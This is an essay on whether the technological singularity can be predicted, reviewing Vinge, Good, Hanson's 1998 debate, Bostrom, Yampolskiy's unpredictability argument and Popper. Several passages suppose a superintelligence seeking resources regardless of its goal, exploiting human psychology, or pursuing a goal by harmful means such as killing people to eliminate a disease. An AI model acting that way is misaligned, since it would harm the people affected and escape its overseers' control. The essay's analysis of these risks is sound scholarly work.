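# Can the technological singularity be predicted?

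## What would it mean to predict the singularity?

The technological singularity is a supposed point at which intelligence greater than our own drives technological change beyond human control or understanding. Most accounts involve a superintelligence, an intelligence that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. This could be a computer program or a human with an enhanced brain. Writers have long disagreed about whether anyone can predict the singularity, and they often mean different things by predicting it. Some mean giving a date, while others mean describing the world afterwards. They also use "unpredictable" to mean anything from uncertain to unknowable.

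Discussions of the singularity usually start with an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, a founder of game theory and a pioneer of computing. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which Ulam wrote gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. Ulam summarized the conversation in one sentence, without quoting von Neumann or mentioning thinking machines or a date. He told the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, to whom he sent the first draft of the obituary, that he had written it in haste (Ulam, 1957). The computer scientist Amnon Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, therefore reads too much into the sentence when he credits von Neumann with having forecast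 the singularity's arrival.

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, which both men knew. The function 1/z has an ordinary singularity at zero, where its size grows without limit from whichever side z approaches. The function e^(1/z) has an essential one. It grows without limit as z approaches zero through the positive numbers and shrinks to nothing as z approaches through the negative numbers. If z may be a complex number, the function comes as close as you like to any value in every neighbourhood of zero, however small. Ulam may have intended only a loose metaphor, but it suits a failure of extrapolation, because the function's behaviour near zero doesn't settle what happens at zero. He also described von Neumann's own habit of forecasting in mathematical terms, as "a sort of analytic continuation" of history (analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it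 is first known). Von Neumann guessed most of the political and military events of the Second World War correctly, but he then expected an almost immediate calamity after it that never came.

Knowledge need not end where a formula breaks down. In *Singularities as Hints, Unrelated to Reality*, the astrophysicist Piet Hut (2017) points out that singularities in physics have always been a sign that new laws or regularities take over where the old formula fails.

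In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) proposed a mechanism, which Ulam's sentence lacks. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind, and that people would not need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine.

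### Three meanings of the word

Later writers attached the word "singularity" to several ideas. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on artificial intelligence and a founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted them into three schools and gave each a core claim and a bolder one.

"Accelerating change" is the school of the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Its core claim is that new technology helps create more technology, so change speeds up, while people expect about as much change as they have lived through. Its strong claim is that the change also follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so we can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

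Good proposed the idea of an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's strong version compares it to a nuclear chain reaction in which each improvement in intelligence triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Good's argument doesn't establish this condition. It shows only that a better machine is possible at each step, and the gains could still dwindle. Suppose each improvement triggers k more on average. The total number of improvements, including the first, is then 1 + k + k² + k³ and so on. If k is 0.9, the total comes to ten and the process stops. If k is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, and the process continues until something outside the formula, such as a physical limit, stops it. Whether k exceeds 1 depends on how hard it is to improve a mind, which someone could in principle investigate beforehand.

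Yudkowsky's remaining school, the "event horizon", belongs to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993) describes a point at which people must discard their old models. The school is named after the boundary around a black hole. Eden explains that not even light escapes from behind this boundary, so nobody outside can observe what happens within. The core claim is that minds better than ours will make a future different in kind from the present. The strong claim is that this future is "absolutely unpredictable", because only a mind at least as smart as a superintelligence could know what the superintelligence would do.

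Only this school makes unpredictability part of the definition. A growth curve can steepen, and machines can improve one another, whether or not anyone predicted it. But a horizon is the limit of what some observer can see, so if the observer can see past it, it isn't a horizon. Even in this school, complete unpredictability is part of only the strong claim, since a very strange future could still be partly foreseeable.

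Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three ideas together. Their core claims support one another, but their strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law (the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip) past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines. That prediction contradicts both the event horizon, under which nobody can predict what happens after that point, and the intelligence explosion, in which progress would then run much faster than the old curve.

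Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of the term, one of which is a "prediction horizon". Eden instead finds three features common to all careful accounts: acceleration, superintelligence and discontinuity. But he explains discontinuity as an event horizon, a point past which we can neither understand nor foresee events, which makes unpredictability part of every version. This step seems too quick, because an abrupt change can be predictable. Water changes abruptly when it freezes, for example, and we can predict when it will freeze by measuring its temperature.

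### Bostrom's three claims

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already pulled the idea apart in 1998, in a comment on Vinge's essay, and Sandberg credits him with first noticing the main groupings. Bostrom's names for the pieces are useful because each is a claim that can be true or false separately:

- **Verticality:** technological development becomes extremely fast, so that a graph of progress points almost straight up.
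- **Superintelligence:** someone creates minds that exceed human intelligence.
- **Unpredictability:** beyond a certain point we can foresee next to nothing.

Vinge seemed to believe in Verticality, Superintelligence and Unpredictability, but Bostrom could not tell whether Vinge's definition of the singularity included all three. Suppose progress does go vertical and superintelligence does arrive, but people foresaw much of what came next. One could say that the singularity did not happen, or that it happened and Vinge was wrong about its nature. Bostrom called this a purely verbal question. He cared about the case itself, which he thought was a real possibility. He regretted that some people had made Unpredictability a defining feature, because it created a mental block. Including it in the definition also answers the question of prediction before anyone has looked at the evidence.

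Vinge did not give the claims equal weight. In a reply quoted by the economist Robin Hanson, he called Verticality just a plausible side effect of creating superintelligence. In his later book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom replaces the word "singularity" with more exact terms.

### Four things to predict

One can try to predict whether a singularity will happen, when, by what route, and what will follow. A person may be confident about one of these and have nothing to say about another. Good had no doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He expected the first machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, but he would not guess how later machines would work, since machines would be designing them. He had also committed himself to very little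 about what would follow. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he allowed for either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. No one built an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but his guess about neural circuitry has proved much better, since artificial neural networks now underlie the leading AI systems.

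Vinge's answers were just as uneven. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated his ideas on an internet mailing list, he joined in and ranked some outcomes by likelihood, though he called it foolish to bet. He ranked a very fast transition growing out of networks of many small devices first, and no singularity at all second, because programmers never learn to manage the complexity of their software. He therefore left open whether a singularity would happen, but had a view on the most likely route. He wrote that the form of the world afterwards was "not at all specified or restricted", though he enjoyed speculating about it.

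It is easy to confuse whether the singularity will happen with when. A forecast that it will happen *eventually* can't be refuted however long we wait, so it gives us little information. Hanson thought most thoughtful people would accept that superhuman machines may well appear sometime in the next billion years, if our descendants survive and keep improving their technology, and that we can hardly picture the world those machines would make. Vinge's claim was radical because he put all this within a few decades, with the transformation itself taking perhaps a few years.

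The route to the singularity also matters because it affects the pace. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes an explosion that needs only AI-driven improvements in software, one that also needs AI-driven improvements in chip technology, and one that needs chip production as well. Training a new model takes much less time than building a factory, so knowing the route would tell us something about the speed even if we didn't know the starting date.

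### How strong is "unpredictable"?

In the weakest sense, something is unpredictable if nobody can forecast it with certainty. Nearly everything people forecast is unpredictable in this sense, so that would not set the singularity apart.

A stronger claim is that nobody can do better than chance, as with the next number on a fair roulette wheel. This may be true only because of what people know at the time. Nobody could predict when Halley's Comet would return until Edmond Halley worked out its orbit.

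The strongest claim is that no forecast is possible even in principle, so no new theory, evidence or effort would help. Bostrom read Unpredictability this way, as the claim that we cannot know about the world after the singularity, not just that we know little about it. He argued that if we really could not anticipate how present actions would affect that world, we would have no reason to try to make the singularity go well rather than badly.

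Michael Nielsen, a physicist known for his work on quantum computing, proposed in another 1998 comment on Vinge that an event is at least partly predictable if we have reason not to give all the possible outcomes equal probability. His example was the 1996 American presidential election. Nobody could be certain beforehand that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the available information made it very likely, so the election was unpredictable only in the weakest sense.

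Nielsen's test is useful because it is easy to pass: one good reason to think one outcome more likely than another is enough to refute the two stronger claims about that event. Applying it requires care about what counts as an outcome. If the choices are "utopia" and "extermination", equal ignorance gives each a probability of one half. Adding "something in between" lowers each to one third, though nobody has learned anything. Unequal odds therefore show knowledge only if they come from a reason rather than from how someone listed the outcomes. A forecast can also pass the test and still be too imprecise to act on.

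Vinge may never have meant the strongest claim, that the future is literally "unknowable". After their exchange, Hanson was mostly satisfied that he did not, and found it hard to object to Vinge's more careful phrase, "qualitatively less understandable". A world can be much harder to understand than ours and still pass Nielsen's test in many respects.

### Machines that copy themselves and machines that evolve

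Another reason to doubt prediction is that machines able to reproduce and evolve might change in directions nobody chose, even if they are no smarter than we are.

A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself, given suitable surroundings. A computer worm, for example, is a replicator on a network of vulnerable machines but does nothing when its code is printed on paper. Heritable variation means differences between replicators that they pass on to their copies. Suppose a robot builds more robots from stored instructions and gives each one a copy of those instructions. The new robots will inherit a change to the instructions, but not a scratch on the first robot's casing.

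Selection is the spread of variants that leave more copies than others do. Suppose a hundred of these robots each leave two robots in their place after every round of copying, and one robot with altered instructions leaves three. After twelve rounds, if parts don't run out, there are 409,600 ordinary robots and 531,441 altered ones, so the altered robots are now the majority. This can happen without anyone intending it, though a breeder who picks which machines may reproduce is also practising selection.

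A machine can copy itself without evolving. The artificial-life researchers Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin use the name "standard-replicator" for a machine that makes faithful copies, considered apart from any capacity to evolve, and "evo-replicator" for a self-reproducing machine that can also evolve. An evo-replicator must produce some altered copies that still function and reproduce with their alterations intact, a capacity biologists call evolvability. Copying errors alone don't guarantee this. Most random changes to a computer program break it, and if all of a robot's altered offspring fail to work, none of their alterations are passed on.

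An engineer with the plans of a standard-replicator knows what its descendants will be like after a thousand rounds of copying, because they will be like the original. She only has to work out how many there are. With an evo-replicator, however, the plans describe only the ancestor. Later generations depend on which changes happen to occur, and which of them help a machine reproduce in surroundings that the machines may themselves be altering. She would still have some reason to expect variants that copy themselves well to outnumber those that copy themselves badly, and by Nielsen's test that is enough to count as a prediction.

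## Is the world after superintelligence unknowable?

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" in 1982, on a panel at an artificial intelligence conference. He put the idea into print in January 1983, in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*. The *Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction* reprints the main passage under *Singularity*. Vinge wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that the world would then pass "far beyond our understanding". He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. He believed that it already troubled some science-fiction writers, because it made realistic stories about an interstellar future impossible. To set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, a writer needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough that the world stayed intelligible.

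He developed the argument in *Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium. Science-fiction writers, he wrote there, increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to place their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations ended in the unknowable, and soon. Neither text sets the argument out in steps, but together they amount to this:

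1. People will create minds with greater-than-human intelligence.
2. Those minds, rather than people, will then drive progress.
3. Nobody can work out what a much greater mind will think of or do.
4. So nobody can know in advance what the world will be like once such minds drive its progress.

The argument that the world after superintelligence is unknowable depends mostly on the claim that nobody can work out what a much greater mind will do. That claim is more plausible for some kinds of greater mind than for others. Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for something more than that. He imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight. If a superintelligence were merely fast, we could follow its thoughts given a record of them and enough time. Vinge's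 claim that we can't foresee what happens after superintelligence therefore depends on strong superhumanity, which he admitted was hard to describe precisely.

### The novelist's difficulty

Vinge had met the problem as a young writer. In *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*, he recalls planning a story about a device that raises intelligence. He would first write about testing the device on a chimpanzee and later write "the important story, the one with a human hero". The chimpanzee story appeared in 1966 as "Bookworm, Run!". The editor John W. Campbell supposedly told Vinge that he couldn't write about a superhuman mind, according to *If We Can't Imagine Human Superintelligence, Can We Describe It in Fiction* (2025), on the blog Classics of Science Fiction.

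Writing a character cleverer than yourself is hard because you have to supply the clever ideas. An author can spend a month on what the character works out in a second, or invent the solution to a mystery first and then plant the clues. But these tricks only imitate speed and knowledge, and they can't produce a thought that no human could have.

The blog Classics of Science Fiction points out that writers have kept attempting what Campbell supposedly ruled out. The results do little to refute him. Many writers simply gave their superhumans godlike powers. Arthur C. Clarke wrote two classic novels about people who turn into something greater, but he didn't explain the change scientifically, and the blog calls his new humans "almost impossible to imagine".

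However, we can know facts about things we can't imagine. Nobody can picture a ten-dimensional cube, but we know it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 corners. A novelist needs to know what a superintelligence would say in a particular scene, while a forecaster may only need to know whether it will try to get more electricity. So the novelist's difficulty is good evidence that we can't foresee the details of a superintelligent world, but much weaker evidence that we can't foresee anything about it.

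Vinge made general forecasts about the world after superintelligence in the 1993 paper, and he would have had no grounds for them if that world were completely unknowable. He expected strongly superhuman minds to communicate far faster than speech or writing allows, and to copy and merge pieces of themselves. He also expected machines of roughly human ability to have plenty of uses as parts of larger systems.

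### The 1998 debate

Hanson organised the most thorough early examination of Vinge's argument, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, because he thought conversations about the singularity tended to range too widely to test any one idea. He invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did. Vinge replied to each comment, and two weeks of open discussion followed in September 1998. The critics mostly attacked Vinge's claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Vinge remarked in his replies that people had usually doubted whether anyone could build a machine as intelligent as a human.

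Hanson focused on a comparison he quoted from Vinge, that posthumans are as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Vinge (1998) stood by it, half in jest, in *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list. He expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee "(or a goldfish :-)" and a human.

Hanson replied that the comparison puts all creatures on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that none can understand a creature much higher up. He thought understanding depends more on a threshold. Theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a vast range of claims, and restricted systems, which cannot. Goldfish don't understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought. Humans have general language, can think abstractly and already know a good deal about minds, so Hanson expected us to understand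 much about more capable minds. The best account of those minds might need concepts nobody has developed yet, but he saw little reason to think no one could explain them to us. He also pointed out that a group can understand and manage things too complex for any one member.

I think Hanson's argument defeats the goldfish comparison. A goldfish can't understand a human however patiently we explain ourselves, and Vinge doesn't show that we would be in the same position with a superintelligence. Understanding an explanation is still different from making a prediction. A good student can follow a proof that she could never have found, but only after someone else has found it. Hanson's argument therefore gives us more hope of understanding a superintelligent world once we are in it, with help, than of describing it beforehand.

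It also leaves open whether there is another threshold above ours. Damien Sullivan, another of the thirteen commenters, argued that there is none. He thought that people seem to be universal Turing machines, or at least able to act like them. These are idealised computers that can carry out any computation any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If so, a superintelligence would differ from us as a computer with more memory and a faster processor differs from an older one. He regarded the belief that it would differ from us in kind, as a computer differs from a wristwatch, as a matter of faith. He conceded that some ideas might be too big for our minds to hold, and that beings a thousand times faster than us might overwhelm us in practice.

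That concession matters a great deal for prediction, because working through a machine's steps by hand could take far too long. Suppose a machine performs 10¹⁵ elementary steps per second and a person with pencil and paper performs one. The person would need about 32 million years to reproduce one second of the machine's activity, so her forecast would come long after the event. She also might not understand what she had computed, since one can follow every instruction in a program without knowing what the program is for. Sullivan's argument shows at most that there is no absolute barrier, and Vinge did not insist on one. He told Sullivan that he didn't expect superhumans to discover first causes or to compute effectively with infinite numbers.

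Sullivan made another argument in the discussion among Finney and colleagues, one that doesn't depend on the theory of computation. He observed that reportedly no one person fully understands a Boeing 747. Companies can already produce things too complex for any individual mind, so in a sense we already live among superintelligences, and we can still predict a fair amount about what they will do. But companies are made up of people, who work at human speed and can usually explain their own part of the job. These traits help us predict what companies will do, and an artificial superintelligence might have none of them.

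Hal Finney, a programmer on the list, used the comparison with lower animals to argue that we might draw some simple conclusions about posthumans without understanding their thoughts. Insects don't understand anything in our sense, he wrote, but their instincts embody a model of the world, and we can ask how well that model handles humans. Butterflies treat people as large animals and avoid them, which is sensible because people sometimes catch butterflies. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have thrived alongside us. These insects predict almost none of our behaviour, but they predict the aspects that matter to them quite well.

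Finney's examples are biased toward species that survived, though. Natural selection adapted lice and cockroaches to people over many generations of contact. Animals on uninhabited islands often showed no fear of the first hunters who landed there, and some of those species are now extinct. We would be meeting a superintelligence for the first time, so we would have to get our model of it from theory.

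### Forecasts from physics

Nielsen's test for partial predictability requires only a reason to think some outcomes more likely than others, and he looked for such reasons in physics and computer science. He argued that even if a superintelligence could do anything the laws of physics allow, we would still have plenty to work out, because we don't know everything those laws forbid.

His first example was Einstein's special theory of relativity, which implies that anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send them backwards in time. We have no evidence that signals can travel backwards in time, and good reasons to think they can't, so faster-than-light communication is probably impossible for any mind, however intelligent. Nielsen's other main example from physics was the no-cloning theorem of 1982, which states that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Physicists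 proved it from elementary facts that they had known since the 1920s. Theories that we already have may imply other limits on superintelligence that no one has noticed yet.

Nielsen also described a computational limit using a problem called Succinct Circuit Value, which is to find the output of an enormous logic circuit from a short description of it. Computer scientists have proved that no step-by-step method without random choices can solve every case efficiently, so even modestly sized cases can take impossibly long. Nielsen added that the proof extends to quantum computers, but it does not. Most experts expect that quantum computers can't solve the problem efficiently either, but nobody has even ruled out an efficient method for ordinary computers that make random choices.

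Vinge accepted the main point. He had once suggested that any goal people could state and objectively measure might be attainable after the singularity, but he now agreed that Nielsen had given good examples of clear goals that are unattainable.

These limits rule out some things a superintelligence might do, but they still allow an enormous range of possible futures. Nielsen wasn't sure that anyone could say much about future social, political and economic institutions, since forecasting them is already hard today. The limits also depend on our physics being right. People in the tenth century would have been badly wrong about what would be possible in the twentieth, and we can't be certain that we are the first generation to have found the true laws. Still, some laws have survived so many tests that it would be strange to consider a perpetual-motion machine as likely as a better battery.

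Nielsen also questioned the step from unknowable minds to an unknowable world. Superintelligent machines might want resources or surroundings that people don't use, much as bacteria flourish alongside us without competing for our jobs. Parts of human life could then remain about as predictable as before. The philosopher Max More argued that a superintelligence would need money, equipment and people's cooperation to change the world, so slower organisations would hold it back. Vinge's argument holds only if superintelligence takes over nearly everything that matters to us, and does so fairly quickly.

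### Forecasts from values

Bostrom went further than Nielsen and predicted what a superintelligence would do. He expected it to start colonising space in a sphere that would grow at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. He didn't explain why in his comment, but the natural reason is that more matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. He also said that if many independent agents competed, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable. For example, a seller who always charges less than her costs will go out of business, whatever she is thinking. But Bostrom suspected that there might not be several competing agents.

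He then proposed the "track hypothesis". People will create the first superintelligence, or become it, so they should be able to influence its values. Intelligence alone would give it no reason to abandon its most fundamental values, and with advanced technology it could make the world conform to them. To predict the distant future, we should therefore ask which values the most influential people are likely to hold when someone creates the first superintelligence. Each plausible value defines an "attractor", a state of the world that contains as much as possible of what that value favours. The world will probably settle into one of these few states, as a train ends up at the terminus of whichever track it has taken.

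If the dominant value is pleasure, Bostrom would predict that the superintelligence would gradually arrange the matter in its region of space into whatever structures produce the most pleasure. He admitted that we might be unable to work out what those structures are or imagine how that pleasure would feel. In that sense posthumans might be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but we could still predict useful things about them.

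This argument treats a superintelligence's power as a reason for confidence, because a very powerful agent's future depends mostly on what it wants and less on luck and other people than a weak agent's does. But to predict that future, we have to know what the agent wants. Bostrom allowed that a superintelligence could end up with values its makers never intended, but he thought this would take a serious mistake. If such mistakes are easy to make, the list of tracks becomes very long, and surveying the values of influential people won't tell us which ones to include. Bostrom gave the absurd but harmless-sounding example of a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to make as many park benches as possible. He found it hard to see why anyone would build one, but someone might do so by accident.

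People's values may also be a poor guide to the outcome even if nobody makes a mistake. Most people want several things and disagree about how to trade them off, so "as much as possible" of their values may not describe a single state. If several superintelligences with different values had to share the world, the result would depend on how they bargained or fought, which the track hypothesis doesn't describe.

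### What Vinge conceded

Vinge told Hanson that he had no "killer argument" against the view that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way. He reduced his position to the claims that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He said he had borrowed the word "singularity" for a place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description becomes necessary. This is much milder than his 1983 comparison with the centre of a black hole, because it implies that what lies beyond the singularity can still be described.

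Vinge sketched a superhuman that we might understand fairly well. The self-aware part of a human mind is probably only a small part of it. A superhuman might likewise have a self-aware part not much deeper than a human's, which makes decisions on the advice of a far more capable unconscious. It would seem like a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge said he found this more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, although his intuition still favoured the strong claim of unknowability.

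In *Singularity*, another message to the list, Hanson (1998) found the result disappointing. He complained that Vinge now seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans" and would not defend his more dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast. The complaint describes the debate fairly, since Vinge preferred exploring scenarios to arguing for one. But the reduced claim still has content, because past advances have also brought big changes without becoming so much harder to understand.

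Vinge's retreat didn't last. A few years later he told the interviewer Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after the singularity is "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side", and added that his opinions hadn't changed substantially. Later in the same interview he called that world only "probably unknown from our perspective", so perhaps his exact wording shouldn't be given too much weight. He also described how novelists get around the problem. They can invent a disaster that sets technology back, or keep the superhuman minds out of view. In his own space operas he divided the galaxy into zones that limit how far progress can go.

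I think the milder claim survives the debate, for a reason its critics don't really address. We usually predict other people by putting ourselves in their place and asking what we would do, which works because their minds resemble ours. We couldn't do this with a superintelligence, so we would have to rely on what we know about its goals and limits. We use the same kind of reasoning to predict markets and epidemics, but we can rarely use it to predict what a particular trader or patient will do.

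### Yampolskiy's proof

Twenty-one years after the debate, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to turn part of Vinge's intuition into a theorem. Yampolskiy's claim is that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions that a smarter-than-human system will take to achieve its goals, even if we know the goals. His proof is by contradiction:

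1. Suppose that a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So that person would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The step from predicting a superintelligence's decisions to being able to make them assumes that the person predicts them unaided. Suppose a superintelligence publishes its plans for the year and keeps to them. Anyone who reads the plans can predict its actions, but reading them doesn't make anyone superintelligent. A person might also predict a superintelligence by running an exact copy of it on a faster computer. If the person and the computer together count as being as intelligent as the superintelligence, the proof still holds, but it no longer rules out prediction by people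 with good tools.

Even with that assumption, the theorem shows only that a person will fail to predict at least one of a superintelligence's decisions. Someone who correctly predicted 999 out of every 1,000 would not contradict it. Yampolskiy himself writes that unpredictability doesn't rule out statistical forecasts that do better than chance. His theorem is therefore compatible with comfortably passing Nielsen's test, and it doesn't support the idea that we can know nothing about a superintelligent world.

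Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, the result that no single method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output. But the theorem applies to unintelligent programs too, so it can't explain why greater intelligence should be harder to predict. It also doesn't prevent us from proving things about a particular program. For example, programmers prove that particular sorting programs always finish with the list in order, without knowing what will be on the list.

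Another of Yampolskiy's sources suggests that we can sometimes predict a system's behaviour while ignoring the details. Israeli and Goldenfeld studied cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Some automata are "computationally irreducible", meaning that the only way to find their detailed behaviour is to run them step by step. Yampolskiy reports that Israeli and Goldenfeld could still predict some of these systems at a coarser scale, by replacing the original with a simpler automaton that reproduces its large-scale behaviour without the small details.

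### Predicting a stronger chess player

Chess is the clearest example of how someone can predict the result of a mind's actions without predicting the actions themselves. The developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, did not know which move it would make on each turn. If they could always have worked out its next move in their heads, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. This is a small-scale version of Yampolskiy's proof, and it works better for chess because skill at chess consists only of choosing good moves.

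But the developers could predict that Deep Blue would try to win, and they had reason to think it might succeed. Chess ratings make such forecasts precise. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated *d* points above her opponent should score, on average, 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) points per game, where a win counts as one and a draw as a half. An advantage of 400 points gives about 0.91, and an advantage of 800 gives about 0.99. These forecasts don't require predicting any individual moves. Even with a generous fifty per cent chance of guessing each of the stronger player's moves, a spectator has about one chance in a trillion of getting forty in a row.

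Yudkowsky, whom Yampolskiy quotes, distinguishes this kind of unpredictability from randomness. A player who picks legal moves at random is also hard to predict move by move, but we can be confident that she will lose to a competent opponent. The stronger player surprises us because she finds better moves than we would. Contributors to the website Arbital use the term "Vingean uncertainty" for our state of mind when, as an agent becomes more intelligent, we become less confident about its exact actions and *more* confident about their final outcome. They reject the idea that we can know nothing about minds greater than ours.

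Yampolskiy proposes measuring unpredictability by "Bayesian surprise", the difference between what an observer believes before and after seeing something. A common version multiplies each hypothesis's new probability by the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one, then adds the results. If you first think two explanations equally likely and then become 90 per cent sure of one, your surprise is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. This can't be right for every question, because in the chess case a wider gap makes the stronger player's victory less surprising to us, even though it makes her moves more surprising.

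We can predict that a grandmaster will win because we know she wants to. If she had secretly agreed to lose, or was letting a child win, her skill would make our forecast worse. We may not know what a superintelligence wants. Yampolskiy admits that in most real cases people may not know a system's overall goal precisely, or may know it only in abstract terms such as "make the world better". His main theorem assumes that we know the system's goals, so in this respect it understates the difficulty of prediction.

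We might still be able to predict some of what a superintelligence would do. The Arbital contributors imagine finding a giant alien machine with superconducting cables. We could infer that the cables carry electricity efficiently without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, energy, materials and continued operation are useful for a great many goals, so a superintelligence would probably seek them whatever else it wanted. This reasoning is the best support for Bostrom's colonisation wave. It predicts what a superintelligence would gather, but not what it would do with those resources, which is what most people would like to know.

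Designers may also be able to learn about an agent's goals before they run it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff argue that we may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design, or choose a design for the consequences we want. Deep Blue's makers knew its goal in advance because they had built it to look for winning moves. Whether the makers of a superintelligence could know its goals in advance depends on how well they understand what they have built. They would have less evidence about its goals if those emerged from training than if they had written the goals themselves.

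Victory in chess also has no side effects. Once the game is over, it makes no difference whether the winner sacrificed her queen, so predicting the result is enough. Outside chess, how an agent achieves its goal can matter more than the goal. Yampolskiy points out that there are countless paths to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks most of them are unsafe. Suppose we ask a superintelligence to eliminate a disease and are certain that it will succeed. It might find a vaccine or kill everyone who could catch the disease, and our forecast would be correct either way.

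Chess has fixed rules, and both players know every legal move, even if only one of them can tell which is best. The laws of physics are the nearest equivalent in the wider world, but we know them incompletely and have explored only a tiny part of what they permit. In Arbital's terminology, an agent is strongly "cognitively uncontainable" if it can win by using options that we didn't imagine and wouldn't understand if we glimpsed them in advance. Arbital gives human psychology as a domain where this seems likely, because psychology is complicated and past discoveries about how to exploit it have often been surprising. Unlike a weaker chess player, people trying to forecast a superintelligence have to consider that it may invent new options.

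## Can future inventions be predicted at all?

Vinge expected prediction to fail once minds greater than ours drive progress. Other writers have argued that it fails long before that, in any society that keeps learning new things. Their arguments don't assume superintelligence, so they also count against forecasts of ordinary technology.

### Popper and the growth of knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper attacked theories that claim to find the laws or rhythms of history and to foretell its course from them. One of his main targets was Marx's theory that capitalism must give way to socialism. Richard McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the argument as Popper condensed it in his preface:

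1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of our scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. So we cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism fails in its basic aim.

The answer depends almost entirely on whether we can predict the growth of our own knowledge. Popper found the claim that we cannot "convincing in itself", because if knowledge really grows, we can't know today what we will only know tomorrow. He admitted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had a more formal one. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes that proof's conclusion from the preface, that no predictor can predict its own future results. For example, a mathematician who wants to know now what she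 will have proved by next year would have to do next year's reasoning in advance, and if she succeeded, she would already have the proofs.

McDonough attributes Popper's confidence to his belief that the world is more like a cloud than a clock, meaning that no fixed laws determine what happens next. But the argument about predictors would also hold in a deterministic universe, because a mathematician there would still have to finish a calculation before she knew the answer.

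McDonough cites Malthus's prediction of mass starvation as a forecast that new knowledge overturned. Malthus reasoned from limited resources and a growing population, and could not have known how much farming would improve. Marx's forecast had a further problem, because it added to people's knowledge. Capitalists could read his account of how capitalism would collapse and change their practices to prevent it.

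Popper still thought that economists could predict what would happen under specified conditions, and that history was unpredictable only to the extent that new knowledge influences it. The singularity is therefore particularly hard to predict, since on most accounts it consists of a rapid growth in knowledge. Good's intelligence explosion and Kurzweil's curves are forecasts of how knowledge will grow, so anyone who uses Popper's argument to show that the world after the singularity is unpredictable should also doubt that we can predict the singularity itself.

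However, we can often know today *that* we will know something tomorrow, without knowing what. In 1990 the scientists of the Human Genome Project didn't know the sequence of the roughly three billion letters of human DNA, but they predicted that they would have it within fifteen years. In 2003 they announced that it was essentially complete. They already had a method that worked and needed only to make it faster and cheaper. Forecasts are much less reliable when nobody has a working method. The physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades, but seventy years later there was still no fusion power station.

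Popper's argument rules out stating the content of a discovery before anyone makes it, but still allows predictions that someone will solve a particular problem. It doesn't show that such predictions are reliable.

### The wheel

The moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre lectured on the unpredictability of human affairs in 1972 and developed Popper's point in *After Virtue* (1981). He was attacking the idea that social scientists and managers can foresee and control what people do. This attack was part of what Blakely, in *New Left Humanism, Analytic Philosophy, and Aristotle*, describes as a decades-long critique of the human sciences.

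MacIntyre imagined two people talking in the Stone Age. One predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. The other asks what a wheel is, so the first describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle. He then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. To predict a radically new concept, you have to state it, and then the concept already exists.
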